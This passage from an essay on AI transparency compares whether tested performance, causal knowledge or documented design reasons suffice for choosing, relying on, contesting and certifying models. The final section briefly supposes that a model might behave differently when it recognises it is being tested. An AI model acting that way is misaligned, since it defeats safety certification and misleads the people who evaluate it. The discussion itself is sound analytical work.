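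London's rule that hospitals should use a model only where someone has tested it depends on facts about each run, such as which version is running and what data it receives. He doesn't ask for functional or structural transparency. Durán and Formanek require enough structural transparency to verify the code. Rudin wants developers to build in functional transparency from the start. A refused loan applicant mostly needs run transparency, to check that the lender used the right data, but also needs to know enough of the general rule to see what would have changed the result.

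Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters, but she objects to relying on it alone because often the only way to check a computed result is to compute it again. In those cases, transparency gives researchers another way to find faults. She also reports that doctors distrust diagnostic tools that give no reasons, and don't use them even when the tools have reduced errors. That complicates London's case, since an accurate model can't help patients if their doctors don't use it.

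Durán and Jongsma reply to this kind of demand in a passage that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes. They argue that transparency at best contributes to trust in an algorithm and is not by itself a sufficient reason to rely on it. The apartment-price example supports this argument, because people who could see exactly how the model worked still accepted a prediction that was far too high.

### Records of why the rule is what it is

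Suppose a lender's model deducts ten points from anyone who applies between midnight and 5 a.m. The rule is easy to read, and thorough tests show that it makes the model more accurate. A nurse who works nights can avoid the penalty by applying at noon, but she may still reasonably ask whether a lender should be allowed to use such a rule.

Selbst and Barocas argue that neither testing nor inspection answers her. They acknowledge that explanations can respect people's dignity and help them get a better result next time. But they think that most law and policy has a further purpose:

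1. The main reason to demand an explanation is to judge whether the basis for a decision is acceptable.
2. A description of a model's rule doesn't settle this by itself, so people fall back on intuition about whether the rule makes sense.
3. Machine learning is most valuable when it finds real patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition can't judge those.
4. So people also need to know why the rule is what it is, which requires evidence about how the model was developed.

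In the invented example, the lender's records might show that a program searched 2,000 possible features and kept the time of application because it slightly improved accuracy. They might show that nobody asked who applies at night, or that the developers checked the effect on shift workers and tried a version without the rule. The finished model would be identical in each case, so inspecting it couldn't reveal which of these happened.

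This is a reason to document models, because developers know what they tried and can write it down with modest effort, without solving any interpretability problem. It also exposes a weakness in telling people only what change would have altered a decision. Selbst and Barocas object that such statements help people follow the rules without addressing whether the rules are fair.

Design records also have weaknesses, and Selbst and Barocas claim only that they can sometimes justify a model. The records may be a tidy account that a careless team wrote afterwards, and a model can follow a bad rule even if its developers were careful. Models also have features that nobody chose. If a smile detector relies on teeth because of its random seed, the records can show why the developers didn't notice, but not why this copy differs from one trained with a different seed.

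Readers also need to know how to interpret a record, and some buyers of the health-cost algorithm may not have known how. *Seeing without knowing* sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and likewise questions whether seeing inside a system is enough to understand or govern it.

### What each position requires for four purposes

The table compares what a person would need under each position. Some entries extend the arguments to purposes that their authors did not discuss.

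| Purpose | If tested performance is enough | If causal knowledge is also necessary | If the rule must also be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Trials on similar patients, compared with current care | What the model relies on, to show which conditions need testing | What the model predicts, and which alternatives the developer rejected |
| Relying on one output | Evidence that this case resembles the tested ones | The factors that produced this output | The intended use and its limits |
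| Contesting a decision | Error rates for similar people, or a new decision by a more reliable method | What would have changed the result, and enough of the rule to dispute it | Why the developer allowed the factor that counted against the person |
| Certifying safety | Failure rates in every foreseeable condition, measured again after each change | Evidence about which internal steps could cause dangerous behaviour | The risks the developer considered, and its reasons for accepting those that remain |

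The argument for relying on tested performance alone is strongest when a hospital is choosing a model. If it has run a good trial on its own patients, it can reasonably buy the more accurate of two models without knowing how either works. It should still check what each model predicts, because a trial that measures the wrong outcome will favour the wrong model.

**Relying on one output** is harder, because a process that is reliable on average may be unreliable for a particular patient. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán and Formanek's work, argues that responsible users have to assess whether the system is trustworthy rather than assume that a result is correct. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that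 explanations didn't improve team accuracy more than showing the AI's confidence did, though they tested online workers, not clinicians. For now, a doctor probably learns more from the model's confidence and its record on similar patients than from an explanation.

Error rates are not enough for a person to contest a decision unless she can get a new one. Otherwise, she needs a causal explanation of the decision and, if she thinks the rule itself is unfair, the developer's reasons for it.

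**Certifying safety** is a hard case for all three positions. By the same calculation as for the auditor's 3,000 patient records, a certifier would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses. The tests would all have to be like real use, and the model would have to behave the same way even when it recognised a test. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the causes well enough to calculate how a bridge will behave under expected loads. Nobody yet understands a large language model that well, so a certifier who required such understanding would have to reject every such model. Relying on test results instead would leave some rare failures unmeasured.
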